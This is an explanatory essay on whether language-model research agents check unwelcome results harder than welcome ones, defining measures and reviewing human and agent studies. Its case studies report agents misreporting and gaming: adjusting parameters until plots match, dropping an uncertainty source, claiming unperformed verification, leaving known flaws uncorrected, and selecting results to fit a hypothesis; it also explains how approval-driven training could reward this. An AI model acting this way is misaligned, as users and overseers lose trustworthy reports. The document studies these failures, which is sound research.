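# Do language-model agents check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones?

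## What unequal scrutiny is and how to measure it

Unequal scrutiny means checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1970s, and the same question now arises for AI systems that analyse data and run experiments with little supervision. Suppose a hospital asks such a system whether text-message reminders have reduced missed appointments, and adds that it expects they have. The system joins the table of messages to the table of appointments, finds 12 per cent fewer missed appointments among patients who got a reminder than among those who did not, and reports the figure without checking further. Now suppose it finds 12 per cent more instead. It goes back through its code and discovers that the join has dropped every patient with two phone numbers on file, which makes the comparison worthless. The same fault was present in the first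 case, but the system didn't find it because nothing about the welcome result prompted it to look.

An agent is a language model that can run code, open files and call other tools, read the results and decide what to do next. Agents already work in research, where they generate hypotheses, write code, run experiments and draft reports (*Beyond Execution*, 2026). An agent's scaffold, or harness, is the software and standing instructions around the model that let it act as an agent. A trace is the record of one run, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' outputs.

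The model and the scaffold both affect what an agent does with a result. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a small comparison of different models on the same scaffold, which keeps a registry of hypotheses to which the agent attaches its results as evidence. Over three runs each, GPT-5.5 reached a verdict on every hypothesis, while GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36 per cent open. In one run, the older GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses, ran computations, and abandoned all three hypotheses without attaching any results. This is an example of evidence non-uptake, which means obtaining a result and going on without using it.

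The working hypothesis is the claim an agent is currently testing or relying on, whether it formed the claim itself or took it from someone else. The stated expectation is what the user says, or clearly implies, the result will or should be. A confirming result agrees with the working hypothesis or the stated expectation, and a disconfirming result disagrees with one of them. Either kind of result may be correct or mistaken. In the hospital case, the working hypothesis and the stated expectation are the same claim, so we can't tell from it which of them affected the level of scrutiny.

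Several causes could produce the same unequal checking. One is confirmation bias. *Confirmation Bias and Organized Skepticism* repeats Nickerson's 1998 definition of it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways partial to existing beliefs, expectations or a hypothesis in hand. Another is sycophancy, where an agent shifts its answers or conduct towards what the user appears to believe or want, at the expense of accuracy. Unequal checking can also be reasonable, since a surprising result is often more likely to be wrong. Finally, a careless agent that ignores evidence of every kind may look biased in a handful of traces.

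### Where a hypothesis can distort an inquiry

A hypothesis can distort how an investigator chooses tests, checks their results, and weighs or reports the outcome. Psychologists have written most about the choice of tests. Their standard task comes from Wason (1960), who told people that the triple 2-4-6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. As McKenzie recounts in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, most people guessed something like "increasing by two" and proposed triples such as 8-10-12. They were told that each triple fitted, because the actual rule was "numbers in increasing order", and they announced the wrong rule with high confidence.

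Wason took this as a refusal to risk disconfirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987) disagreed in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, arguing that people follow a positive test strategy, in which they test cases where they expect the property to occur. Whether this misleads them depends on how the guess relates to the truth. If the guess is "increasing by two" and the true rule is "increasing", no positive test can refute the guess. If the true rule is "consecutive even numbers", only positive tests, such as 1-3-5, can refute it. The supposedly more critical strategy of trying triples that break the guessed rule would never expose the error. Klayman and Ha also distinguished the positive test strategy from the habit of discrediting or reinterpreting information that counts against a hypothesis, which is also called confirmation bias.

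Checking comes after the test has run, when the agent either accepts the result or looks into it. That choice affects the weighing and reporting, since a result that the agent has examined and thrown out never reaches the report. McKenzie argues that a one-sided choice of tests is inefficient but need not produce false confidence, provided that the person allows for it when evaluating the answers. In principle, an agent could allow for one-sided checking in the same way, by noting that it had accepted a welcome figure unchecked and trusting the figure less. But it would have to keep track of what it had not checked and tell the reader.

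A study that counts which experiments an agent chooses measures search, while one that tracks how much the agent's stated confidence changes measures belief revision. Search and belief revision are both closely related to checking, but neither kind of study measures checking itself.

### What counts as a check

A check is an action that could show a result to be wrong. A person or model labeling traces needs rules for applying this definition, and the following would be workable.

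| What appears in the trace | How the coder counts it |
|---|---|
| Re-run | A check, if something could come out differently: a new random seed, freshly loaded data. Running identical code on identical data will mostly reproduce the same mistake. |
| Code or data audit | A check, if the agent opens the code or data after seeing the result and inspects the part that produced it. |
| Second method | A check, if the agent answers the same question by another route and compares the two answers. |
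| Changed specification | A check only if the agent keeps both answers in view. The coder also records whether the agent disclosed the change. |
| Untested alternative explanation | No check. The coder records it as explaining away. |

The changed specification is the hardest to interpret, because dropping outliers or adding a control variable can reveal that a result is fragile, but it can also be a way to keep adjusting the analysis until an unwelcome result disappears. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* lists recoding variables among researchers' responses to findings that go against them, along with picking at flaws in the study and mulling over reasons for its "failure". Agents can make similar changes. According to *Beyond Execution*, an agent that finds an experiment hard to run may use a smaller dataset or fewer training steps without saying so, or may test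 a method at a scale too small for its advantage to emerge and then conclude that the hypothesis is false.

An agent explains a result away when it sets the result aside because of an alternative explanation it has not tested. For example, it might write "This is probably noise from the small sample" and do nothing further. If it goes on to collect a larger sample, that is a check. Only remarking that a figure looks odd counts as neither explaining away nor checking.

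For each result, the coder should record whether the agent ran at least one check before accepting, discarding or reporting it. Counting every check instead would let a single run with thirty re-runs outweigh dozens of ordinary ones. The coder should record checks that the scaffold imposes on every result, such as a test suite that runs after each edit, in a separate column, because the agent did not decide on them. Ideally, the coder does not know which answer was welcome.

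Reading traces by hand is slow and, as *Beyond Execution* notes, difficult to scale to long runs. So researchers increasingly have another model read them and test its judgments against people's. In *RECLAIM* (2026), an evaluation of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, Claude Sonnet 5 read each run's transcript and saved evidence, and was instructed to treat the agent's final report as unverified. Human graders, who did not see the model's scores, graded all 396 runs that had started. On whether a run had reproduced the claim, the model and the human graders agreed with an F1 of 0.82 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false positives and omissions). That is encouraging, but only one person graded each run, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare it with. Deciding whether a claim held up is also a different task from spotting a check,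 so a model used to identify checks would need its own validation.

### Two gaps and four cells

With checks coded, the first measure is a difference between two rates:

scrutiny gap = share of disconfirming results checked − share of comparable confirming results checked

A positive gap means that the agent checks unwelcome results more often. It does not yet show any harm, because the unchecked results may all have been right. For that, experimenters need to know where the errors are, and the simplest way to know is to put them there. A planted flaw is an error that experimenters place in the data or code to see whether the agent finds it. The second measure uses these:

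missed-flaw gap = share of planted flaws missed when the flawed result confirms − share missed when it disconfirms

Both measures come from a four-cell design. The result either confirms or disconfirms, and the pipeline that produced it is either sound or has a planted flaw. The figures below are invented and assume 100 runs per cell.

| | Sound pipeline | Pipeline with a planted flaw |
|---|---|---|
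| Result disconfirms | 70 of 100 checked | 70 of 100 checked, 30 flaws missed |
| Result confirms | 25 of 100 checked | 25 of 100 checked, 75 flaws missed |

The agent checks 140 of the 200 disconfirming results (70 per cent) and 50 of the 200 confirming ones (25 per cent), so the scrutiny gap is 45 percentage points. If every check finds the flaw, the agent misses 30 of 100 flaws when the result disconfirms and 75 of 100 when it confirms, so the missed-flaw gap is also 45 points. With this many runs, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 points on the scrutiny gap and 12 on the missed-flaw gap. A real experiment of this size could therefore detect a large asymmetry but might well fail to detect a small one.

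The two gaps agree here only because checks in the example never fail. Let *c* be the share of flawed results that the agent checks and *f* the share of those checks that find the flaw, with subscripts D and C for disconfirming and confirming results. If flaws come to light only through checks, the agent misses a share 1 − *cf* of them, and

missed-flaw gap = *c*<sub>D</sub>*f*<sub>D</sub> − *c*<sub>C</sub>*f*<sub>C</sub>

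If checks find half the flaws behind both welcome and unwelcome results, the missed-flaw gap in the example falls to 22.5 points while the scrutiny gap stays at 45. An agent can also have a missed-flaw gap without a scrutiny gap. For example, an agent might check half of the results of each kind but only glance at the welcome ones. If its checks find 90 per cent of flaws behind unwelcome results and 50 per cent behind welcome ones, its missed-flaw gap is 20 points, which counting checks alone would not reveal.

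The example also shows how checking affects what gets reported. The agent began with 200 results on each side. Suppose it withdraws each result in which it finds a flaw and reports the rest. It then reports 175 confirming results, of which 75 are wrong, and 130 disconfirming ones, of which 30 are wrong. A reader who sees only the reports will find more results for the hypothesis than against it, and 43 per cent of the confirming results will be wrong, compared with 23 per cent of the disconfirming ones. This can happen even if no report contains a false statement about what the agent did.

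The sound cells, which contain no flaws to miss, measure the opposite error. An agent that distrusts a correct but unwelcome result may "repair" working code until it gives the expected answer, and only runs with a sound pipeline can show how often this happens.

The word "comparable" matters in the definition of the scrutiny gap because if the flaws behind disconfirming results are cruder than those behind confirming ones, the agent will find more of them whatever its leanings. One remedy is to keep the data, the code and the flaw the same and change only the hypothesis, so that the same number confirms the first run's hypothesis and disconfirms the second's.

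Among recent experiments, *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) comes closest to this design. Liu and Gao asked language models to judge whether C and C++ functions contained security vulnerabilities, and supplied notes from a program-analysis tool, some true and some fabricated. The fabricated notes were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an added check was absent. Liu and Gao compared each fabricated note with true notes about the same operations in the code. Across eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, the models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances. They caught fewer of the real vulnerabilities when given false assurances than when given true notes, by up to 19 points. False alarms made no model significantly less accurate.

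This comes close to a missed-flaw gap, with two differences. The two directions are "safe" and "unsafe", and neither is a hypothesis the model had formed or a result the user had hoped for. The outcome is also a verdict and a written dispute, rather than the trail of tool calls a full agent would leave. Liu and Gao also found a problem that affects any such measure. Some models flagged nearly every function as vulnerable, so a false alarm could hardly make them flag more, and simply comparing accuracy made them look immune. The scrutiny gap has the same weakness, because it is zero both for an agent that checks everything and for one that checks nothing. Any report of the gap should therefore include the two underlying rates.

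### The same pattern in people

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave the classic statement of the idea that people apply a double standard to evidence. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, they wrote that people accept confirming evidence "at face value" and subject disconfirming evidence to critical evaluation. They recruited 24 students who favoured the death penalty and 24 who opposed it, and showed each student two fabricated studies, one finding that executions deter murder and one finding that they do not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as better conducted by 3.1 points, and opponents rated the other study as better conducted by 1.8. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online and got differences of 3.2 and 2.8. The slanted ratings replicated well, but Guess and Coppock dispute the original paper's further claim that mixed evidence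 moves the two groups' views further apart.

Ratings, however, measure how people weigh evidence rather than how hard they check it. Edwards (1996) points out that Lord and colleagues suggested harder scrutiny as the explanation for the ratings. Ditto and Lopez (1992) came closer to measuring checking itself. They had people test their own saliva with a paper strip for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The strip behaved the same way for everyone, but people were told different things about what it meant. Those who believed that it showed a deficiency took longer to accept the reading, and more of them tested themselves again. This design uses the remedy described above for making results comparable, which is to keep the result the same and reverse its meaning.

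A famous example from physics is less well documented. Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment put the charge of the electron at 159.2 zeptocoulombs (a zeptocoulomb is 10<sup>−21</sup> coulombs). The accepted value is about 160.2, which is roughly 14 of his standard errors higher according to *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024). In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) noted that later measurements crept up towards the right value instead of jumping to it. His explanation was that physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason it might be wrong, and that when the number was closer to his "they didn't look so hard". Feynman inferred this from the drift of the published values, without any record of who checked what.

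Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes how Nichols and Hull, the first to measure the pressure of light, reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1 per cent. Later reanalysis found a wrong constant, logarithms to the wrong base and several unit errors, and correcting these raised the discrepancy to 10 per cent. Jeng thinks it reasonable to suppose that they would have checked the arithmetic more carefully had the mistakes worsened the agreement with theory, which is plausible but untestable. Jeng also summarises a review by Rosenthal (1978) that provides firmer evidence. It covered some 140,000 observations from 21 psychology studies, and about two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, where an unbiased process would give half. However, observers could produce this surplus by making more favourable errors or by catching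 fewer of them, and the total does not distinguish between the two.

The evidence from people is mixed. In *When to trust the data*, Penner and Klahr (1996) gave 120 students a version of Wason's task and told half of them that up to a fifth of the answers might be false. In fact, a fifth were. Earlier experiments by Kern and by Gorman had found that people blame error mostly when an answer contradicts their guess. Penner and Klahr suspected that this was an artefact of Wason's original rule, under which contradictions are rare, and that people may take them for errors simply because they expect errors to be rare too. To test this, they added narrower rules that made contradictions common. The students then identified 58 per cent of the false yeses and 64 per cent of the false noes, which was not a reliable difference. More than 80 per cent of the proposed triples were positive tests, so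 a false yes mostly confirmed the student's guess and a false no mostly contradicted it. The missed-flaw gap, as defined above, was therefore about 6 points, although 60 people is too few to rule out a larger one.

Their second experiment used only a narrow rule, and the students again found false yeses and false noes at similar rates (53 and 61 per cent). But 66 per cent of the trials they marked as suspect had contradicted their hypothesis. This difference between suspicion and detection is a reason to measure both gaps. Penner and Klahr's objection to the earlier work also applies to agents. If nearly all the results in an experiment confirm the hypothesis, the agent may check a contradicting result because it is unusual, not because it is unwelcome. The four-cell design avoids this problem only if the agent meets both kinds of result equally often.

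## The view that agents protect their own hypothesis

An agent might check unwelcome results harder even when no user has told it which results would be welcome. Suppose the hospital asks only whether reminders affect missed appointments, and the agent writes in its plan that reminders probably reduce them. If the agent then accepts a decrease without question but audits its code when it finds an increase, the hospital's wishes can't explain the difference, but the agent's own hypothesis might. This view assumes only that writing down a claim makes the agent more likely to produce text and actions that agree with it, not that the agent wants anything.

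*Failing to Falsify* (2026) offers some evidence for this view. It had eleven language models form guesses and propose tests of them, in a task much like Wason's. To varying degrees, the models proposed tests that fit their guess, and some kept a wrong guess as a result. Nobody in the task hoped for a particular answer. Success rates ran from 6 to 78 per cent, and models with more of this bias tended to succeed less often. But the task measured how models search for evidence, not how they check results, and Klayman and Ha's defence of the positive test strategy applies to models too. Recent models that reason at greater length also showed less of the bias, so it may not be a fixed feature of language models.

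### How an early hypothesis could shape a run

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything in the model's context. An agent's context includes its task, its earlier notes and code, and the outputs of its tools. An agent's bias towards its own hypothesis could build up in four steps.

1. The agent writes down a hypothesis, often before it has seen any data, and the hypothesis stays in the context.
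2. The agent writes its plan, code and notes with the hypothesis in view. Models learn from documents that usually go on to support the claim they open with, so text that agrees with the hypothesis is a likely continuation.
3. A result arrives. If it agrees with the hypothesis, the likely next step is to move on. If it disagrees, the context holds one line against the hypothesis and perhaps hundreds that assume it is true. "There must be a bug in the join" reconciles them, so the agent goes looking for a fault, or simply asserts one.
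4. The agent writes its report around a headline. It may list objections further down, but nothing forces it to go back and change the headline.

This view is plausible, but the evidence for it is patchy, and neither of the following findings is about checking. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, amplifies early commitments instead of correcting them. In the belief-revision tests of *DERELAB* (2026), some models correctly labelled new evidence as weakening a conclusion but almost never changed their answer.

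If agents protect their own hypothesis, they should check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones even when the user expects no particular result. This gap should shrink in experiments that hide an agent's earlier answer from it, and should be the same whether the headline claim is positive or negative.

### Confirmation bias in 800 research runs

The largest collection of relevant cases comes from Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 research tasks, of which seventy were open-ended and thirty had a score to improve. Each task gave the agent the background and an unresolved question but withheld the paper's findings. The agent had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run an experiment, analyse it, write a paper and review that paper. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once, for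 800 runs averaging 92 steps. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.7-Max ran in the Claude Code scaffold, GPT-5 mini in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI.

Human experts read runs and listed 45 failure patterns. A judge agent running Claude Opus 5 then inspected each run's logs, code, data and report and recorded the problems it found. In a second pass, a judge matched each problem to a pattern. The list defines confirmation bias as focusing on favourable data while ignoring failed sanity checks and counterevidence.

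The judge found confirmation bias established in 258 of the 800 runs (32 per cent) and present in a qualified form in another 162. The established cases ranged from 24 in 100 runs for GPT-5 mini to 42 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest failures overall but had 37 cases of confirmation bias.

Confirmation bias ranked only 24th of the 45 patterns. In the most common pattern, found in 83 per cent of runs, the agent reviewed its own work, identified a serious flaw and left it uncorrected. In 61 per cent, the agent acknowledged counterevidence during the analysis but ignored it in the conclusions. Both patterns look like the fourth step of the mechanism. Fei and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a self-review is more text from the same model and nothing in the system requires the agent to change the report in response. But an agent that neglects evidence of every kind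 would also show both patterns.

### A refutation that the agent defended

Fei and colleagues' example of confirmation bias is a run by DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agent used data it had simulated itself to test whether models could detect slip. Its main conclusion was that the hypothesis was refuted, because no model exceeded 85 per cent on that data.

In the "Alternative Explanation" part of its discussion, the agent asked whether its synthetic data might be harder than real data, so that the experiment underestimated the accuracy models could reach. This was the right objection, and the agent called it plausible but then dismissed it on three grounds. It cited a pattern in the gains from frequency analysis, but that pattern followed from how it had constructed the data. It cited a score of 100 per cent in a condition with no touch, but that was irrelevant to how hard slip was to detect. It also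 compared two quite different kinds of model, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network, but the comparison didn't settle the matter either.

The agent already had better evidence from the first version of its simulation, in which the slip signal had an amplitude between 0.4 and 1.2 and accuracy reached 100 per cent. In the version behind the headline result, the amplitude was about 0.15, which was weak relative to the noise. The "refutation" therefore depended on how faint the agent had made the signal. An obvious check was to repeat the comparison over a range of amplitudes and see where accuracy fell below 85 per cent.

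If the agent was protecting anything, it was the conclusion it had reached most recently. That conclusion was negative, so the bias can't simply be a preference for positive findings. Nor was the agent defending its original hypothesis, which the earlier score of 100 per cent appeared to support. Protecting the latest conclusion fits the mechanism, but counting it as evidence makes the view harder to refute, because almost any report with a wrong headline and a weak rebuttal can then count as an example.

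The case also has more innocent readings. Fei and colleagues regard the fainter signal as a way of engineering a null result, but a simulation in which models score 100 per cent may be too easy to be informative, and making it harder is reasonable. The task prompt also told agents to name an alternative explanation and say why they had or hadn't ruled it out, which may be why the agent produced three bad rebuttals.

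Two runs by Qwen3.7-Max come closer to the third step, in which the agent treats a contrary result as a fault, although the paper presents them as examples of other patterns. In one, the agent predicted a crossover between different forms of battery degradation. A single form dominated throughout, and the agent reinterpreted the result as a series of transitions within that form. In the other, a simulation of archive work contradicted the agent's hypothesis. The agent declared its metric flawed because it trivially favoured AI for being faster, rewrote the simulation with a new metric, and never delivered an answer. The complaint about the metric may well have been correct, but we would still need to know whether the agent would have made it if the result had agreed with its hypothesis.

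However, in a run by MiniMax M3, a surprising result got no more scrutiny than a welcome one might have. The agent's battery model implied that one kind of damage was almost undetectable, although the source paper had detected it. The agent presented this contradiction as a critical finding, but it came from a tenfold unit error in the agent's own work.

### How far to trust the labels

Fei and colleagues tested the judge against three experts' labels for 50 of the runs. Across all 45 patterns, 85 per cent of the judge's labels matched the experts', and the judge found 81 per cent of the failures the experts found. There is no separate figure for confirmation bias, which is probably harder to identify than, say, a broken output file.

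The procedure also encouraged the judge to find problems. Its instructions called for 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, with fewer allowed for very limited runs, and an automatic checker normally rejected any write-up with fewer than 28. After a rejection, the judge had to list at least five more issues than it had before. The agreement figures imply that the experts and the judge each marked 10 or 11 patterns per run in the sample of 50, whereas the judge marked nearly 16 per run across all 800. Either the sampled runs had fewer problems than the rest, or the judge applied labels more readily outside the sample. Either way, agreement in the sample is only weak support for the 32 per cent figure.

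The 32 per cent figure is the share of runs in which an agent favoured evidence for its conclusion. It includes failures of weighing and reporting as well as checking, so even if accurate, it would not measure how much harder agents check unwelcome results than welcome ones.

### Results adjusted to look right

In *vibe physics* (2026), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation over two weeks in December 2025. His account appears on the website of Anthropic, which develops Claude. He gave Claude only text prompts, and he chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check the work.

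Within three days, Claude had written a 20-page draft with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read it properly, he found that Claude had been "adjusting parameters to make plots match rather than finding actual errors". He later asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three standard sources of variation. The resulting plot looked excellent, but Claude had dropped one of the sources after deciding it was too large, then altered the curve because it wasn't smooth enough.

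The most serious error was in the formula the rest of the paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without modifying it, and did not find the mistake on its own. Schwartz attributes this to Claude "fooling itself" into thinking that what it already had was correct. Once he told it which part was wrong, Claude derived the right version. Claude also claimed to have verified things it hadn't checked, and it tended to stop looking for errors after finding one.

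This resembles the proposed asymmetry, since plots prompted changes when they looked wrong but no search for mistakes when they looked right. However, the changes were often cosmetic, and adjusting a parameter until two curves agree does not check the result.

The account also supports a rival explanation, sycophancy. Schwartz writes that Claude "loves to please" and that, when he pressed it to think hard about something, it eventually gave him the answer he seemed to want. He and Claude were both working towards agreement between theory and simulation, so we can't tell whose expectation influenced Claude's work. Some of the errors may have had nothing to do with either expectation. He had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations, and in a few cases all three models missed the same terms, although GPT and Gemini had not written the draft.

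### A false claim from the prompt and a faulty one from the agent

If agents protect their own claims in particular, they should be quicker to reject a false claim that someone else gave them. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, reports a small relevant study in which coding agents had to find a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reached a simulated detector. Claude Opus 4.6 did twenty runs under four prompts, and two Gemini 2.5 models did eight more.

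One prompt gave the agents background notes with the false claim that electrons deliver a larger share of their light in the first moments. All five Claude agents that received it found the opposite in their data and rejected the claim. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and defended it with physics that its own tables contradicted. For example, it claimed that geometry alone spread the muon light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own figure at the nearest distance was 6.7 nanoseconds. Eulig counted seven runs out of 28 in which the result looked right but the agent's explanation was contradicted by its data or went beyond what it had tested.

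The striking contrast within that one run has other explanations. The prompt told the agents to compute the quantity that exposed the false claim, but nothing told them to test their own explanations. The notes had also suggested, partly correctly, that the spread of arrival times would be larger for muons, so the measure the agent defended was not entirely its own idea. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with its own comparison, because the users' hypotheses differ from the models' in content and correctness. Eulig, who coded the runs alone, claims only that the failure exists and does not estimate how common it is.

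### The comparison with human motivated reasoning

Another argument for the view is that models learn from human writing and may have picked up the human habit of defending a favoured conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *CogBias* (2026) traces the theory to Kunda (1990), who argued that confirmation bias serves people's goals. Whether a person is trying to reach an accurate conclusion or a particular one affects how they handle evidence.

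In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether models respond to such aims the way people do. They repeated four political studies that had originally involved 8,558 people. In one, participants read about an energy law, and telling some of them that they would later have to justify their party affiliation pushed their opinions towards their party's position. Pate and colleagues gave the same materials to ten models from five families and compared the models' average responses across conditions with those of the human participants.

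No model's responses showed a strong positive correlation with people's. The highest value in any of the four studies was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini, on a scale where 1 means the conditions fall in exactly the same order and 0 means no relationship. The models' averages ranged from −0.08 to 0.42. Many models declined to answer, and only three gave enough responses for a comparison in all four studies. Asking a subset of models to explain their answers did not produce the human pattern either.

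These results weaken the argument from human writing, at least for political opinions and for the mostly small or older models in the study. They are much less relevant to the mechanism in which an early hypothesis shapes later text, because the models gave opinions on subjects such as fracking and tax cuts. They had not committed to a hypothesis and had no experimental results to check. A model could also score poorly on this comparison because its bias differs from the human pattern.

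Pate and colleagues note that earlier studies found something like motivated reasoning when researchers assigned models a political identity or an occupation and goal. If so, a few lines of context can create a bias that the model doesn't show by default, which is roughly the effect a hypothesis would have under this mechanism. But when Pate and colleagues gave some models demographic profiles in one of their own replications, those models still did not show the human pattern.

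## The view that agents favour the results that users or graders want

On this view, training has given agents a habit of producing results that users or graders (people or programs that score the agent's work) will approve of. When the hospital says that it expects reminders to work, an agent might therefore check a result harder if it suggests that they don't. An agent could have this habit without holding any hypothesis of its own.

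Researchers usually call this sycophancy, but they use the word broadly. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, mention agreeing with a user's false claim, praising the user excessively and withholding corrective feedback. Unequal checking is not quite the same as any of these, because an agent can leave a welcome figure unchecked without flattering anyone. The view also assumes that the agent could have found the flaw if it had looked. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes an analyst model's intelligence (its ability to choose sound methods) from its integrity (whether its conclusions hold steady when irrelevant cues change).

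### How approval could reward unequal checking

Developers train most assistants partly on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. Raters don't always prefer the more accurate answer. As Balani and Panda (2026) recount in *Reporting Under Pressure*, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that assistants shift their answers towards users' beliefs, and traced part of this to preference data that rewarded agreement over correctness. Cheng et al. (2026) add that there has been little commercial incentive to reduce sycophantic answers, because users prefer them and they drive engagement.

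That explains agreement, but explaining unequal checking takes a further step, which an invented example can show. Suppose raters see only the final report and never notice errors. They approve 90 per cent of reports with a welcome result and 60 per cent of reports with an unwelcome one. One result in five has a flaw, a check always finds it, and correcting it reverses the result. A check also takes time, which the agent treats as equivalent to losing 2 percentage points of approval.

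Checking a welcome result will, one time in five, turn a report with 90 per cent approval into one with 60 per cent. That is an average loss of 6 points, or 8 with the cost of the check. Checking an unwelcome result brings an average gain of 6 points for a cost of 2. If *q* is the share of flawed results, *a* and *b* are the approval rates for welcome and unwelcome results, and *k* is the cost of a check, then

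gain from checking a welcome result = −*q*(*a* − *b*) − *k*

gain from checking an unwelcome result = *q*(*a* − *b*) − *k*

Training on this signal would teach an agent to check only unwelcome results, although no rater asked for that. Raters who catch errors weaken the effect. If they reject every report in which they spot a flaw, checking welcome results becomes worthwhile for the agent once they spot more than about 44 per cent of the flaws.

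Developers also train models on tasks that are scored automatically, for example by whether code passes a set of tests. Such a score may track accuracy better than a rater's impression does, but a check that changes nothing does not raise it, and an incomplete test can reward incorrect work. Open-ended research has no answer key, so a grader must judge it largely by how convincing the report looks.

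If agents check some results less carefully because users or graders want them, the difference in checking should reverse when the user hopes for the opposite result, even if the agent's own hypothesis stays the same. The difference should also shrink when the agent has reason to think that someone will inspect its code.

### Reports that change under pressure

Balani and Panda tested how much the wording of a request changes a model's account of statistical results. They wrote four summaries of results from a made-up comparison between a prompting technique and a control. One showed a genuine effect. In another, response length explained an apparent difference. The other two showed no significant difference, one with 120 observations and the other with only 24, too few to tell whether there was no effect or the study had missed one.

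Each summary came with one of four instructions. The neutral instruction was to give a balanced description, and the honest one was to give a plain assessment, including of disappointing results. The critical one was to be "as brutally critical as possible" and look only for weaknesses. The last was to make the strongest evidence-based case that the findings were meaningful. None required a false statement. The model responded 30 times to each of the 16 combinations, for 480 responses.

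A judge model compared every response with the correct interpretation, which the first model never saw. It recorded whether the response had changed the factual claim (for instance, by calling a real effect doubtful) and, separately, whether it had changed the tone. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of responses with a changed factual claim, followed by the percentage with a changed tone.

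| True pattern | Neutral | Honest | Critical | Seeking significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 97 / 100 | 3 / 47 |
| Confounded by length | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 83 | 0 / 13 |
| Null, 120 observations | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 7 / 100 | 0 / 90 |
| Null, 24 observations | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 70 / 100 | 100 / 97 |

The critical instruction had the clearest influence. In 29 of 30 responses, it led the model to cast doubt on a real effect, for reasons such as the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the effect across tasks. The model tested none of these reasons, so it was explaining the effect away. But the user had more or less asked for this by telling it to ignore positive interpretations, so the responses were always likely to differ from balanced ones.

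Under pressure for good news, all 30 responses about the small null study counted as factual changes, but most of them correctly declined to claim a positive effect. Their mistake was to call the result a clean or credible null, which 24 observations could not establish. This is hard to describe as sycophancy, because the user had pushed for a positive finding and received a firmer negative one. In the whole experiment, the judge found only five responses that made a result sound better than it was.

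Balani and Panda say that factual changes were concentrated in two cells, but the critical instruction also changed the claim in 70 per cent of responses about the small null study. They describe the second measure as a change of tone that leaves the facts intact. In three cells, however, most responses were labelled as changing both the facts and the tone, so it is safer to read the measure as any change of tone. They also don't name the model they tested.

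The summary of the confounded result already reported that the apparent effect failed a robustness check in all four groups of tasks. With that information available, pressure changed how the model wrote about the result, but no instruction changed the factual claim in any of the 120 responses.

The main objection to using such evidence is that the model had no data to reanalyse and no code to audit, so the experiment could not have revealed unequal checking. A shifted report does not show that the agent checked welcome results less. The agent might have checked both kinds equally but described them differently, or checked neither.

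### Verdicts that change while the estimates do not

Coding agents with real data can fail in the first of these ways. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two agents whether higher immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each did 20 independent runs, from research plan to written conclusion. Under an ordinary prompt, Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 runs and Codex in 3. Among the human teams, 8 of 72 had declared support.

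In a second set of 20 runs per agent, the prompt told the agent it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces this support and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. Claude Code then tended to include more countries. For example, the share of its models that included Italy rose by 37.5 percentage points. It also tended to use simpler statistical models. Codex kept roughly the same countries but used more elaborate models, and more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and between years.

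None of this changed the answers much. The average estimated effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, but with 20 runs, chance could easily explain those increases. By contrast, human teams with anti-immigration views had reported an average effect of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

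Alizadeh and colleagues may overstate their finding when they say that the stated belief reorganised the agents' methods, since none of the individual changes was statistically detectable. They compared 193 methodological decisions over a small number of runs, so some large differences will appear by chance. A few plans did show the belief's influence. An earlier version of the paper quotes one in which Claude Code expected support for the hypothesis and proposed a test "more — not less — capable of detecting an effect". In another run, it adopted a weaker rule for declaring support, and its result met that rule at exactly *p* = 0.050.

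A third, blunter prompt told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code now declared support for the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, while Codex did so in 5. Claude Code reversed its conclusion even though the share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, well within the margin of error.

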